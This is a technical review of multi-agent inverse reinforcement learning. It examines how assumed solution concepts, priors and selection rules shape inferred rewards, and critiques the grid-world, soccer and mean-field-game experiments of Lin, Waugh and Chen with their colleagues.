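The stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma show how the constraints differ. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The table shows whether the true rewards satisfy the constraints for each behaviour the observer might see.

| Observed behaviour | Central controller | Nash or correlated | Adversarial | Coordination |
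|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both hunt hare | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both cooperate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Both defect | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither the central-controller set nor the Nash set contains the other. The coordination set lies inside both, because when an outcome gives each player its maximum, the total is also highest and no player can gain by deviating.

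Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so one might expect the correlated-equilibrium assumption to permit more rewards. With independent players the two sets of rewards are identical, as they were at the bridge. Adding the utilitarian selection rule makes the correlated set smaller than the Nash set or equal to it, because the observed behaviour has to beat more rival equilibria. For independent players the sets are nested as follows:

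$$\text{coordination}\subseteq\text{central}\cap\text{Nash}\subseteq\text{utilitarian correlated}\subseteq\text{utilitarian Nash}\subseteq\text{Nash}=\text{correlated}.$$

All of these sets contain the all-zero reward, because it makes both sides of every inequality zero. The constraints also don't determine the scale of the rewards, since doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits. Replacing "at least as good" with "strictly better" would exclude the zero reward, but the remaining rewards would still fit after being multiplied by a tiny positive number. It would also exclude every mixed equilibrium, because a player who mixes must be indifferent between the actions they mix.

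The zero reward also explains why these algorithms can't fail visibly, since it is always a solution when every reward is unknown. In the bridge example, the central-controller assumption had no solution for data A only because the observer already knew that crossing alone was worth 1. Without that knowledge, a central-controller algorithm would assign the same total reward to all four joint actions, because all four occur in data A. This would imply that crashing is no worse for the drivers as a team than any other outcome.

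### Picking one reward

For the central-controller, adversarial and coordination assumptions, Lin and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu^i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma^i$. They set the likelihood of the demonstrations to 1 if the observed behaviour is a solution under the proposed rewards, and to 0 otherwise. The demonstrations therefore exclude some rewards but don't rank the others. The most probable reward is the permitted one closest to the prior mean:

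$$\min_{r^1,r^2}\;\tfrac12\sum_i (r^i-\mu^i)^{\!\top}(\Sigma^i)^{-1}(r^i-\mu^i)\quad\text{subject to the constraints.}$$

If the prior mean satisfies the constraints, the algorithm returns it unchanged. With a prior centred on zero, it therefore returns zero whatever the players did. With such a prior on the crash cost at the bridge, the most probable value given data B is zero under both correlated equilibrium and central control, although the posterior means are positive.

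The prior matters even more under central control, where the demonstrations constrain only $r^1+r^2$. If both players' priors have the same covariance matrix, the algorithm splits any correction to the sum equally between the players. The difference between the two recovered rewards then equals the difference between the two prior means, whatever the demonstrations are.

The prior's covariance matrix determines which rewards vary together. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) uses a simulated soccer game as its test case, and its informative covariance matrix encodes the belief that a shot's chance of scoring depends only on the shooter's position. With the vaguest prior mean, switching to that matrix cut the average error in the inferred scoring chances from 0.45 to 0.07, though the demonstrations and the solution concept stayed the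 same.

Another approach picks the reward that makes the observed action beat the alternatives by the widest margin, less a penalty for non-zero rewards. Lin and colleagues use it in their version of the method of Reddy and colleagues, which they call d-MIRL (decentralised multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning). For player 1,

$$\max_{r^1}\;\sum_s\min_{b^1}\Bigl[V^1(s)-\sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2\mid s)\,Q^1(s,b^1,a^2)\Bigr]-\beta\lVert r^1\rVert_1 ,$$

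subject to the Nash constraints, where $\lVert r^1\rVert_1$ is the sum of the rewards' absolute values and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum should run over the actions that player 1 was not seen to take. Lin and colleagues print it over all actions, but the observed action has a margin of zero, so that version would always return the zero reward.

Mixed strategies cause the same problem. A player who mixes is indifferent between the actions in the mix, so the smallest margin in that state is zero and only the penalty remains. Given data A from the bridge, this rule returns zero for every reward. It suits players who always take the same action in a given state.

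Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010) used a similar rule in the early centralised method, described in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example was a simulated road network with signals at four junctions and a central controller that maximises a weighted sum of the junctions' rewards. Zero rewards satisfied the constraints, so they maximised the margin over the second-best action, capped the size of the rewards and added a penalty.

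The network had about 40 million joint states, too many for one linear programme, so Natarajan and colleagues gave the junctions equal weight and inferred each signal's reward separately. The demonstrations came from hand-written rules for the individual signals. In this experiment, the central controller affected how the researchers used the rewards much more than how they inferred them.

Natarajan and colleagues also tried three penalties on the same demonstrations. Penalising the sum of absolute values left most rewards at zero. Penalising squares gave most states non-zero rewards that differed modestly, and penalising the largest absolute value produced sharp differences between states. They showed these patterns for a few selected states and used only the first penalty in their main traffic test, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the choice of penalty affected the resulting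 policy.

For utilitarian Nash and correlated equilibria, Lin and colleagues had no linear constraints that would single out the best equilibrium. They impose the ordinary Nash or correlated-equilibrium constraints and build the preference for a high total into the picking rule:

$$\max\;\sum_s\bigl[V(s)-\kappa\,(y(s)-V(s))\bigr]-\beta\bigl(\lVert r^1\rVert_1+\lVert r^2\rVert_1\bigr).$$

Here $V=V^1+V^2$, and $y(s)$ is the highest total Q-value of any joint action in state $s$. The gap $y(s)-V(s)$ is what the pair would gain by cooperating fully for one step, and $\kappa$ is its weight. Minimising the gap alone would give the zero reward, so Lin and colleagues also maximise total value. The programme also needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the objective, so without a limit the best value is either zero or infinite.

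Lin and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem that, in games with given rewards, the best correlated equilibrium is the one closest to the cooperative optimum, by a measure related to this gap. But their algorithm holds the behaviour fixed and looks for rewards that bring it close to the optimum, which the theorem doesn't justify. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium and therefore the best one, but its total reward is 2, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation. If rewards can range from 0 to 5 and the penalty is small, the rule returns 5 for each player when both defect and 0 for every other outcome. An inferrer with the correct solution concept would therefore conclude that mutual defection is the best possible outcome for both players.

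The Nash and correlated-equilibrium versions both use this selection rule. When players act independently, the two versions also have the same constraints, so they are the same calculation. Any difference in their output must then come from extra regularisation or from how the software breaks ties between equally good answers.

Inferrers that share a solution concept can also return different rewards. Suppose two hunters both go for stag, and three inferrers assume Nash equilibrium. All rewards lie between −4 and 4, and penalties are small. The Gaussian prior is centred on a guess that a shared stag is worth 2, any hare 3 and hunting stag alone 0, with equal and independent uncertainty about each number. The table shows the rewards each inferrer returns for either hunter.

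| | Both hunt stag | Stag alone | Hare alone | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gaussian prior | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Margin with penalty | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| High total, small gap | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three reward tables satisfy the Nash constraints. If a solver then selects the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward, the hunters hunt stags under the last two tables. Under the Gaussian-prior rewards they hunt hares, for a total of 6 instead of 5, although the demonstrations showed only stag hunting.

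### Maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium

Waugh and colleagues study one-step games and first predict behaviour. In their model, a player's reward for an outcome is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel use, and all players share the same weights $w$. They require the predicted joint behaviour to have no more regret than the demonstrated behaviour, whatever $w$ is.

Waugh and colleagues proved that checking every possible $w$, which would be impossible, is equivalent to checking a finite set of linear constraints. The constraints apply to rules for deviating, such as "whenever the signal recommends the main road, take the back road". The change that such a rule would make to the player's expected features under the predicted behaviour must be a weighted average of the changes that deviations would make under the demonstrated behaviour. Many predictions satisfy the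 constraints, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, i.e. the most random. This choice also minimises the worst-case log-loss, a measure of prediction error that penalises giving low probability to what happens.

The same optimisation also gives the reward weights. Each constraint has a multiplier, which measures how strongly it pulls the prediction away from uniform randomness, and Waugh and colleagues combine the multipliers into an estimate of $w$. The predicted probability of an outcome falls exponentially with the regret that these multipliers assign to it. If all the multipliers are zero, every outcome is equally likely, so a zero reward is no longer consistent with everything the players might do. But the method needs a limit on the total size of the multipliers to produce a single estimate, and too low a limit would exclude the true weights.

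Both this method and that of Lin and colleagues use correlated equilibrium, but Waugh and colleagues allow the demonstrators some regret, whereas Lin and colleagues require exact equilibrium. The methods also use different reward classes, and Waugh and colleagues favour random behaviour where Lin and colleagues favour a high total reward. Comparing the two methods would therefore not isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

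To test their method, Waugh and colleagues simulated seven drivers who each chose one of four routes home, which gives more than 16,000 possible joint outcomes. The demonstrations came from a correlated equilibrium with nearly the highest total reward. The method's predictions improved little after 16 observations, while directly estimating the frequency of each outcome overtook it in accuracy only after about 10,000. When the researchers added a new highway, the method's log-loss was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a logistic model and about 2.7 for the drivers' true behaviour. These results measure predictive accuracy, so they don't show how close the recovered weights came to the drivers' real preferences.

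### What happens when solutions tie

The Gaussian-prior method depends on solutions being unique, because a likelihood of 1 makes sense only if the players could not have done anything else under the proposed rewards. Lin and colleagues state that any reward satisfying their central-controller constraints makes the observed behaviour the unique optimum. But the constraints allow equality, so a reward can satisfy them even if another joint action does just as well.

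Lin, Beling and Cogill briefly considered a better likelihood. If a reward permits $K$ equilibria and the players pick one at random, each equilibrium has probability $1/K$, so rewards that permit many equilibria become less plausible. The zero reward would be the least plausible, because it makes every strategy profile an equilibrium. But they then assumed that every reward of interest has a single equilibrium, which removed the correction.

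Randomly drawn rewards would rarely produce ties, but the optimisation tends to create them. When the prior mean violates the constraints, the closest permitted reward lies on the edge of the permitted set, where at least one inequality holds with equality. Suppose both hunters go for hare, and an inferrer whose prior is centred on the true rewards assumes a central controller. The true rewards violate the constraints. The smallest correction raises each hunter's reward for a shared hare hunt from 3 to 3.5 and lowers each hunter's reward for a shared stag hunt from 4 to 3.5. Both totals are now 7, so a planner that optimised the recovered rewards might choose either hunt.

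The consequences of a tie between equilibria depend on the solution concept. In a one-step game with several coordination equilibria, each player gets the same reward in all of them, and the same is true of adversarial equilibria. Utilitarian equilibria all have the same total reward but can divide it differently between the players. At the bridge, the total is 1 whichever driver always goes, but that driver gets all of it. Bab and Brafman (2008) note that research on multi-agent learning has concentrated on games with a single Nash equilibrium or with equilibria that all have the same value, because researchers can then measure a learning algorithm against a well-defined target.

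In a Markov game, a tie in one state can also change behaviour in earlier states. Suppose the first driver can take a detour worth 0.5 instead of approaching the bridge, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the convention lets the first driver go, approaching the bridge is worth 0.9, so the driver skips the detour. If it favours the second driver, approaching is worth 0, so the first driver takes the detour. The rewards and the solution concept are the same in both cases, so an observer who sees the detour and assumes the wrong convention will infer the wrong rewards.

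## Grid-world and soccer comparisons across five solution concepts

Lin and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2019) tested their algorithms on two grid games and a simplified game of soccer. They used the grid games for central control, coordination equilibrium, utilitarian correlated equilibrium and utilitarian Nash equilibrium, and the soccer game for adversarial equilibrium.

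### Two grid games

In each grid game, players A and B try to reach a home square. Both move at once, one square at a time, in any of four directions. If they try to enter the same square, they collide and return to where they were, except in the bottom row, where collisions don't happen. The players have separate homes in game 1 and share one in game 2, where two barriers each stop a downward move half the time. A player who reaches home gets a reward of 1, the only reward available, and the game ends. Discounting makes earlier arrivals worth more.

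Lin and colleagues produced the demonstrations with a form of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q-values by trial and error. At each update, this version computes the next state's value by applying a chosen solution concept to the players' current Q-values. They ran it under four solution concepts, which gave four pairs of policies for each game.

Three methods were then applied to each pair: the matched inferrer, the Bayesian single-agent method, and d-MIRL, which assumes Nash equilibrium and picks rewards by their margin. All three used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so sampling error did not affect the results.

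The table gives the errors in the recovered rewards.

| Demonstrations generated by | Game | Matched inferrer | d-MIRL | Single-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| Central control | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.106 | 0.060 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 1 | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.409 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 2 | 0.026 | 0.083 | 0.319 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 1 | 0.0013 | 0.089 | 0.287 |
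| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 2 | 0.0000000001 | 0.083 | 0.311 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 1 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.271 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 2 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.283 |

The matched inferrer performs best in every row, and Lin and colleagues conclude that their methods perform much better than the other two. These results don't show that the other two did worse because they assumed the wrong solution concept.

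### What the error measures

Lin and colleagues first rescale each recovered reward vector so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1. They then print this formula, in which $\hat r$ is the rescaled vector and $r$ the true one:

$$\text{error}=\frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac{\lVert \hat r_A-r_A\rVert_2}{\dim r_A}}+\sqrt{\frac{\lVert \hat r_B-r_B\rVert_2}{\dim r_B}}\right).$$

The printed formula takes a square root twice, because the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is already the square root of a sum of squares. An ordinary root-mean-square error would square the norm first. In game 1 each player has 1,152 rewards between 0 and 1, so the norm is at most $\sqrt{1152}$, or about 34, and the printed formula cannot give more than about 0.17. Three of the single-agent errors for game 1 are larger than that. The most likely explanation is that the calculation included the square and the printed formula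 omits it. If so, d-MIRL's error of 0.104 means that its rewards are typically off by about a tenth of the full range. Under the printed formula, the same error would mean more than a third.

The rescaling can also exaggerate errors. Suppose an algorithm recovers every reward in game 1 correctly except one, which should be 0 but comes out as −1. Rescaling then turns every correct 0 into 0.5. Because most of the true rewards are 0, the root-mean-square error is nearly 0.5, higher than any error in the table. The large single-agent errors may therefore come from a few extreme values. Lin and colleagues say that the central-control and coordination methods do well "if the estimated reward can be scaled correctly". An all-zero reward can't be scored because the rescaling would divide by zero.

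A smaller puzzle is how the single-agent column was calculated. The formula averages over both players, but Lin and colleagues describe using the single-agent method to infer only B's reward.

### Two Nash inferrers, two answers

The utilitarian Nash rows give the most informative comparison. The matched inferrer and d-MIRL impose the same Nash constraints on the same policies in these rows, yet their errors in game 1 are 0 and 0.104. The difference must come entirely from how each algorithm chooses among the rewards that satisfy the constraints.

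The picking rule is arguably part of the solution concept here, since Lin and colleagues represent utilitarian selection through the matched inferrer's preference for a high total reward. That could account for some of the 0.104, but not for a perfect score of 0. If neither player randomises, the Nash constraints leave three-quarters of each player's rewards free, which is 864 of the 1,152 in game 1. To score 0, the inferrer had to get all of those right as well, and it could only have done so with information that Lin and colleagues built into the objective.

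They more or less agree, and offer three possible reasons for the near-perfect results: the players always move as they intend, the demonstrations exactly match the equilibrium the inferrer assumes, and the inferrer has strong prior information about the game and penalties that can be tuned to give a good solution. Someone observing real players would not know the true rewards, so could not use them to tune the penalties.

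d-MIRL's own column is the closest the experiment comes to varying the solution concept alone, because the inferrer stays the same while the generating concept changes. Its Nash assumption is correct for the utilitarian Nash data and can be wrong for the central-control data. For example, suppose A is one step from home, B is two steps away and the discount factor is 0.9. A planner would make A wait, so that both arrive together for a total of 1.8. But A gets 1 by going home at once and only 0.9 by waiting, so waiting is not a Nash equilibrium.

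Despite this, d-MIRL's error in game 1 is 0.104 on both the central-control data and the utilitarian Nash data. Across all four concepts and both games, it stays between 0.083 and 0.106. The error was not noticeably larger when the assumption about behaviour was wrong than when it was right.

This could mean that the picking rule matters much more than the solution concept in these games, or that the four pairs of policies are very similar. Lin and colleagues don't report how many of the 72 states the policies differ in. If they differ in only a handful, d-MIRL received nearly the same data each time, and we would expect similar values down the column.

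In the single-agent column, the error for game 1 is by far the lowest on the central-control data, where the method's assumption is most likely to fail. The method assumes that B does the best it can for itself against A's policy, but a central planner may sacrifice one player's reward for the other's. The error is 0.061 on that data and 0.271 on the utilitarian Nash data, where the assumption holds. The priors may contribute to this. Lin and colleagues describe an informative prior for the central-control and coordination inferrers, under which rewards depend mainly on reaching home, but they don't say which prior the single-agent method used.

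### The coordination rows

For the coordination data, Lin and colleagues changed the game so that neither player gets a reward unless both reach home at the same moment. The true rewards therefore differ from those in the other rows, so the errors are not directly comparable.

The change also removes most of the difference between the solution concepts. Both players now always get the same reward, so whatever is best for A is also best for B and for the total. A central controller would choose a coordination equilibrium, and so would two players who settled on the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward. An observer who assumed central control would therefore have been as correct as one who assumed coordination.

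Under the new rule, B's reward for stepping home depends on whether A steps home too, so the single-agent method's restricted reward class becomes a serious handicap. The restriction probably contributes to the method's error of 0.409, the largest in the table. It would remain a problem even if the method's assumption about B's behaviour were exactly right.

### How big is an error of 0.104?

Lin and colleagues also tested the utilitarian Nash inferrer in game 1 assuming that the observer had never seen the players in some of the 72 states. For those states, they used a policy that gives every action equal probability.

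| States with a filled-in policy | Error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.116 |
| 15 | 0.117 |

Even with complete data and a correct Nash assumption, replacing the matched inferrer with d-MIRL therefore increases the error more than losing the policies in five states, and slightly less than losing them in ten. With 15 states filled in, about a fifth of the game, the error is 0.117.

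The first missing state alone adds a surprisingly large 0.052, possibly because filling the gap with random play gives the inferrer false data. If A stands next to home in that state, random play there implies, under Nash equilibrium, that stepping home is worth no more to A than walking into a wall. The true rewards then violate the inferrer's constraints.

### Playing with the recovered rewards

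For the central-control data, Lin and colleagues also tested the recovered rewards by having B work out a new policy from each set while A kept its original policy. They then compared the players' total value in each state with the true optimum. The table gives the mean squared difference, so lower is better.

| Source of B's rewards | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched inferrer | 0.099 | 0.00025 |
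| d-MIRL | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| Single-agent | 0.223 | 0.179 |

The matched inferrer again performs best, but its result in game 1 is odd. Its reward error is only 0.0015, about seventy times smaller than d-MIRL's, yet its loss in value is still half of d-MIRL's. In square-root terms, the players' total typically falls about 0.31 short of the optimum with the matched inferrer's rewards and 0.44 short with d-MIRL's.

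Ties could explain this. If several joint plans are equally good, B may follow its half of one while A follows its half of another, and they collide. That would happen even if B planned with the true rewards. Lin and colleagues don't report B's results in that case, so there is no way to separate losses from bad inference from losses from bad coordination.

Reward error is also a poor predictor of which of the two benchmarks leads to better play. In game 1, the single-agent rewards were closer to the truth than d-MIRL's (errors of 0.061 and 0.104) but led to slightly worse play. In game 2, they were again closer and led to better play.

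### Correlated and Nash equilibrium in Bergerson's review

In the 2021 review of multi-agent methods, Bergerson reproduced the correlated and Nash rows of the error table and described the two approaches as equally accurate. Bergerson repeated Lin and colleagues' explanations for their good results and called for more research comparing the two concepts.

The caution was justified, because each row tests a concept on different data. The correlated-equilibrium inferrer did well on policies from correlated-equilibrium learning, and the Nash inferrer did well on policies from Nash learning, but the results don't show how either would do on the other's data. Testing all four inferrers on policies from all four generators would have taken 16 runs per game. Lin and colleagues ran the four in which generator and inferrer match.

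A swap would not have revealed much for this pair, though, because the correlated and Nash constraints are identical when players act independently, as they do here. A useful comparison would need demonstrations from players who follow a common signal, and an inference method that receives their joint frequencies.

Bergerson concludes more broadly that generalisations of Nash equilibrium, including correlated equilibrium, are better suited to imperfect human behaviour. These two rows don't support that conclusion, because the players were programs that made no mistakes and the Nash inferrer had the lower error in both games.

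### Soccer: one style of play, four inferrers

The soccer game tests adversarial equilibrium. Two players on a four-by-five field try to carry or kick the ball into each other's goal. When they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with a probability called the ball-exchange rate, which was 0.6 in the demonstrations. Each player has a perceived chance of scoring with a kick from each square, ranging from 1 in front of the goal to 0 at the far end. An observer has to infer these chances as rewards, because they are beliefs that guide the players' choices and can't be found by counting goals.

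The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players use minimax policies, which maximise their worst-case result. Lin and colleagues inferred rewards from these policies with four methods. One assumed adversarial equilibrium, one assumed minimax play and a zero-sum game, and the other two were d-MIRL and the single-agent method.

The behavioural assumptions of all three multi-agent inferrers hold here. Minimax play in a zero-sum game is a Nash equilibrium, and Lin and colleagues prove that it is also an adversarial equilibrium. The inferrers differ in which rewards they allow and how they pick one, so the soccer results don't measure how much assuming the wrong solution concept harms reward inference.

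To score the inferrers, Lin and colleagues let players armed with the recovered rewards play each other, 5,000 games per setting, at ball-exchange rates of 0, 0.4 and 1. They preferred this to measuring distance from the true rewards, because their earlier zero-sum study had convinced them that distance can mislead. (The grid-game results still rest mostly on distance.)

They repeated everything with six Gaussian priors, made from three means and two covariance matrices:

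- The weak mean gives a player 0.5 for having the ball and −0.5 for not having it. The medium mean guesses that the goal is somewhere along the correct edge of the field and gives 0.5 for any shot. The strong mean also knows which squares are the goal.
- The weak covariance treats all the rewards as independent. The strong covariance encodes the belief that a shot's chance of success depends only on where the shooter stands, and that all of a player's other actions in a given state have the same reward.

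The next table shows results for the player who used the adversarial-equilibrium rewards, at a ball-exchange rate of 0.4. Each cell gives the percentages of games that player won and lost, and the rest were draws.

| Prior (mean, covariance) | Against true rewards | Against zero-sum rewards | Against d-MIRL rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, weak | 0 / 32.44 | 0 / 2.40 | 0 / 0 |
| Weak, strong | 20.40 / 25.46 | 22.76 / 28.94 | 27.10 / 0 |
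| Medium, weak | 4.60 / 30.12 | 0 / 0 | 6.04 / 0 |
| Medium, strong | 24.86 / 24.94 | 24.86 / 25.12 | 25.28 / 0 |
| Strong, weak | 14.90 / 30.52 | 11.24 / 10.60 | 13.98 / 0 |
| Strong, strong | 25.26 / 24.80 | 25.28 / 25.06 | 24.90 / 0 |

With the same demonstrations and solution concept, the player never beats an opponent who has the true rewards when the prior is weakest, but plays as well as that opponent when the prior is strongest. The failure with the weakest prior makes sense, since a player who gets 0.5 just for having the ball has little reason to risk losing it with a shot.

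Replacing the adversarial assumption with the zero-sum one has a much smaller effect. When the mean is weak and the covariance strong, the zero-sum inferrer's player wins 28.94% of games and loses 22.76%. This inferrer also has the extra, correct information that the two players' rewards are exact opposites. With a medium or strong mean and the strong covariance, the two inferrers' players are evenly matched.

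The player with d-MIRL's rewards won none of its 90,000 games against the adversarial-equilibrium player, under any prior or at any of the three exchange rates, even though d-MIRL's Nash assumption was correct. d-MIRL was at a disadvantage partly because it uses no Gaussian prior, while the rewards it competed against already contained good guesses about where the goals were. Its margin rule also tends to return zero rewards when players randomise, as good soccer players must to avoid being predictable, and a player whose rewards are all zero has no incentive to score.

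Lin and colleagues report that the adversarial-equilibrium rewards also did notably better than those from the single-agent method.

### How much the prior can do by itself

In the earlier zero-sum study, Lin and colleagues varied only the prior, testing six much like those above with the same algorithm. The average error in the inferred scoring chances was as follows.

| Mean of the prior | Weak covariance | Strong covariance |
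|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.454 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.217 | 0.039 |
| Strong | 0.206 | 0.026 |

The largest error is about 17 times the smallest. Knowing how the rewards are related helps much more than having a good guess at their values. The strong covariance with the weak mean gives a third of the error of the weak covariance with the strong mean.

The study also tested the recovered rewards in play, over 10,000 games per setting against an opponent with the true rewards. At an exchange rate of 0.4, a player using rewards recovered with the strong covariance won about half of the decided games, whatever the mean. With the weak covariance, the player won about 38% with the medium and strong means and none with the weak mean. A player who chose every action at random won 23%, so even with the right solution concept and perfect data, an algorithm can return rewards that lead to worse play than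 random choice.

The prior has so much influence because the demonstrations do not determine many of the rewards, and how many depends on the conditions under which the players were observed. Lin and colleagues varied the exchange rate in the demonstrations and found that the inferred scoring chances became less accurate as it fell. At low exchange rates tackles rarely succeed, so players prefer to run with the ball. At a rate of 0.2, a player can carry the ball to the goal with a probability of at least 0.8⁴, or 41%, so it never shoots from squares where a shot has a 10% or 30% chance. Its behaviour then provides little information about those chances, and the algorithm relies on the prior.

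### Ignoring the other player

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, used the same soccer game to test whether multi-agent inference improves on single-agent inference. They gave one player the rewards from the single-agent method and the other the rewards from zero-sum multi-agent inference. The players then played 5,000 games per setting. Both methods used the strong covariance. The table gives the percentage of decided games won by the player with the multi-agent rewards.

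| Mean of the prior | Exchange rate 0 | Exchange rate 0.6 | Exchange rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium | 77.13 | 63.23 | 62.30 |
| Strong | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The multi-agent rewards do better than the single-agent rewards in every comparison, even at the exchange rate of 0.6 used to generate the demonstrations. Lin and colleagues suggest that the single-agent method does badly because it treats the opponent as passive, has difficulty with mixed strategies and captures only part of the information in an equilibrium.

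A more specific explanation is that the zero-sum method infers A's rewards from both players' choices, while the single-agent method, like a Nash inferrer, uses only A's. B's choices are evidence about A's rewards because the zero-sum method requires B's policy to be the best reply to A's, and B's rewards are the negative of A's. This extra evidence depends on knowing that the game is zero-sum, which is a fact about the rewards, and much of the advantage might disappear without that knowledge.

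The test also favours the multi-agent method at the playing stage. The single-agent method infers a reward for each of A's actions, averaged over B's behaviour in the demonstrations. Both players then compute minimax policies, which account for every action the opponent might take. The multi-agent rewards suit that calculation because the method that inferred them assumed minimax play, whereas the single-agent method assumed a fixed opponent.

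The prior has a strange effect here too, since the single-agent player wins up to 38% of decided games with the medium mean but none with the strong mean, which has more accurate information about the goals. These percentages leave out draws, so a score of 100 against the single-agent player could mean that it lost thousands of games or lost a few and drew the rest.

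## Assuming a central controller when agents pursue their own rewards

Lin and colleagues tested their reward inference method, which assumes central control, only on policies learned under central control. In *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a method that makes the same assumption on the behaviour of agents who each pursued their own reward.

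The agents belong to large populations, where tracking every pair of agents would be impractical. In a mean-field game, agents are assumed to be interchangeable, and each agent's reward depends on its own state, its action and the mean field, which is the share of the population in each state. A single agent is too small to change the mean field, but the mean field changes if everyone adopts a new policy.

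Let $J(\mu,\pi)$ be the expected total reward of an agent who follows policy $\pi$ while the mean field follows the path $\mu$, and let $\mu(\pi)$ be the path that results when everyone follows $\pi$. In a mean-field Nash equilibrium, $\pi$ maximises $J(\mu,\pi)$ with $\mu$ held fixed, and $\mu=\mu(\pi)$. In a social optimum, the large-population version of central control, $\pi$ maximises $J(\mu(\pi),\pi)$, so the mean field changes with the policy.

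Chen and colleagues compared two inferrers. The population-level inferrer, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2018, assumes a social optimum. Given observed behaviour $(\mu^E,\pi^E)$, it looks for rewards that solve

$$\max_r\Bigl[J_r(\mu^E,\pi^E)-\max_\pi J_r(\mu(\pi),\pi)\Bigr].$$

The individual-level inferrer, which Chen and colleagues introduced, assumes an equilibrium and solves

$$\max_r\Bigl[J_r(\mu^E,\pi^E)-\max_\pi J_r(\mu^E,\pi)\Bigr].$$

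The formulas differ only in whether the population changes when the policy changes. Both objectives reach their maximum, zero, when no alternative does better than the observed behaviour. As with the earlier methods, the all-zero reward always reaches this maximum.

### How the error arises

One of Chen and colleagues' models shows the error. Many firms each sell a product with a quality from 0 to 9. In each period a firm gains 0.03 for every level of its own quality, loses 0.2 for every level of the market's average quality, and loses another 0.2 if it invests. Investment raises quality by a random amount, and quality never falls. The average starts at 4.5, so it is always above 4, the level at which investment becomes less effective. The calculations below use these settings but are not results from the paper.

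A firm with quality 0 gains two levels on average by investing, which is worth 0.06 per period. This repays the cost within four periods of a 50-period game, so a selfish firm invests early on. A planner would never invest, because an extra level of quality gives its owner 0.03 but lowers the firms' combined reward by 0.2 by raising average quality, which reduces every firm's reward.

Suppose we run the population-level inferrer on the selfish firms' behaviour. It models their investment as a planner's choice. A planner would not invest under the true rewards, so the inferrer has to infer different rewards that make investment best for the average firm.

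Deleting the loss from average quality makes the observed behaviour a social optimum, so the fit is perfect. Each firm's reward then depends only on its own quality and spending, so the planner's best plan is for every firm to do what suits it. The firms' choices stay the same, because no single firm could affect the average anyway. A regulator who trusted these rewards would welcome the investment, although each extra level of average quality lowers the average firm's true reward by 0.17 per period.

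The individual-level inferrer doesn't rule out the true rewards, but it can't identify them. It holds the mean field fixed, so the loss from average quality is the same for every policy it compares and cancels out. A loss of 0.2, no loss, and even a gain therefore all fit the data.

Selfish behaviour is rarely socially optimal in mean-field games. In *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018) proved that an equilibrium can be efficient, meaning that the population's total cost is as low as under a planner, only if an agent's position has, on average, no effect on the other agents' costs. Congestion, infection and competition normally violate this condition. In the class of games they studied, if an agent's interaction cost is an average over its encounters with the others, every starting distribution has an efficient equilibrium only if the other agents' positions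 have no effect on that cost at all.

### A social optimum need not be an equilibrium

Chen and colleagues state that a social optimum is a particular Nash equilibrium, the one with the highest return, and that a unique equilibrium must also be a social optimum. Neither is true in general, and their own rock-paper-scissors model is a counterexample. If $R$, $P$ and $S$ are the shares of the population in each state, the rewards are

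$$\text{rock: } 2S-P,\qquad \text{paper: } 4R-2S,\qquad \text{scissors: } 6P-3R.$$

The average reward is $3RP+4PS-RS$, where $R$, $P$ and $S$ are the shares of the population playing rock, paper and scissors. A planner maximises it by assigning half the population to paper and half to scissors, for an average of 1. But the paper players get −1 and the scissors players get 3, so any paper player would rather switch. The only equilibrium has about 34% on rock, 26% on paper and 40% on scissors, and everyone gets about 0.545.

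Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, measure this temptation to switch by the "price of instability", the most that one agent could save by leaving the planner's solution while everyone else stays. This is the agent's regret, and it is zero only under conditions they call untypical.

In the control condition of Chen and colleagues' experiment, the demonstrations come from a social optimum, as one of the two inferrers assumes. The individual-level inferrer assumes an equilibrium, which can be wrong because a social optimum is not always an equilibrium.

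### Five models and a battle game

Chen and colleagues tested both inferrers on five models with 100 agents each. Three supplied equilibrium demonstrations:

- the investment model above
- a malware model, in which computers become more infected unless their owners pay to clean them, and infection costs more when others are infected too
- rock-paper-scissors.

In the other two models, the demonstrations came from a social optimum. In the virus model, people choose between going out and keeping their distance. In the left-right model, agents choose a side and lose reward in proportion to how many choose the same one.

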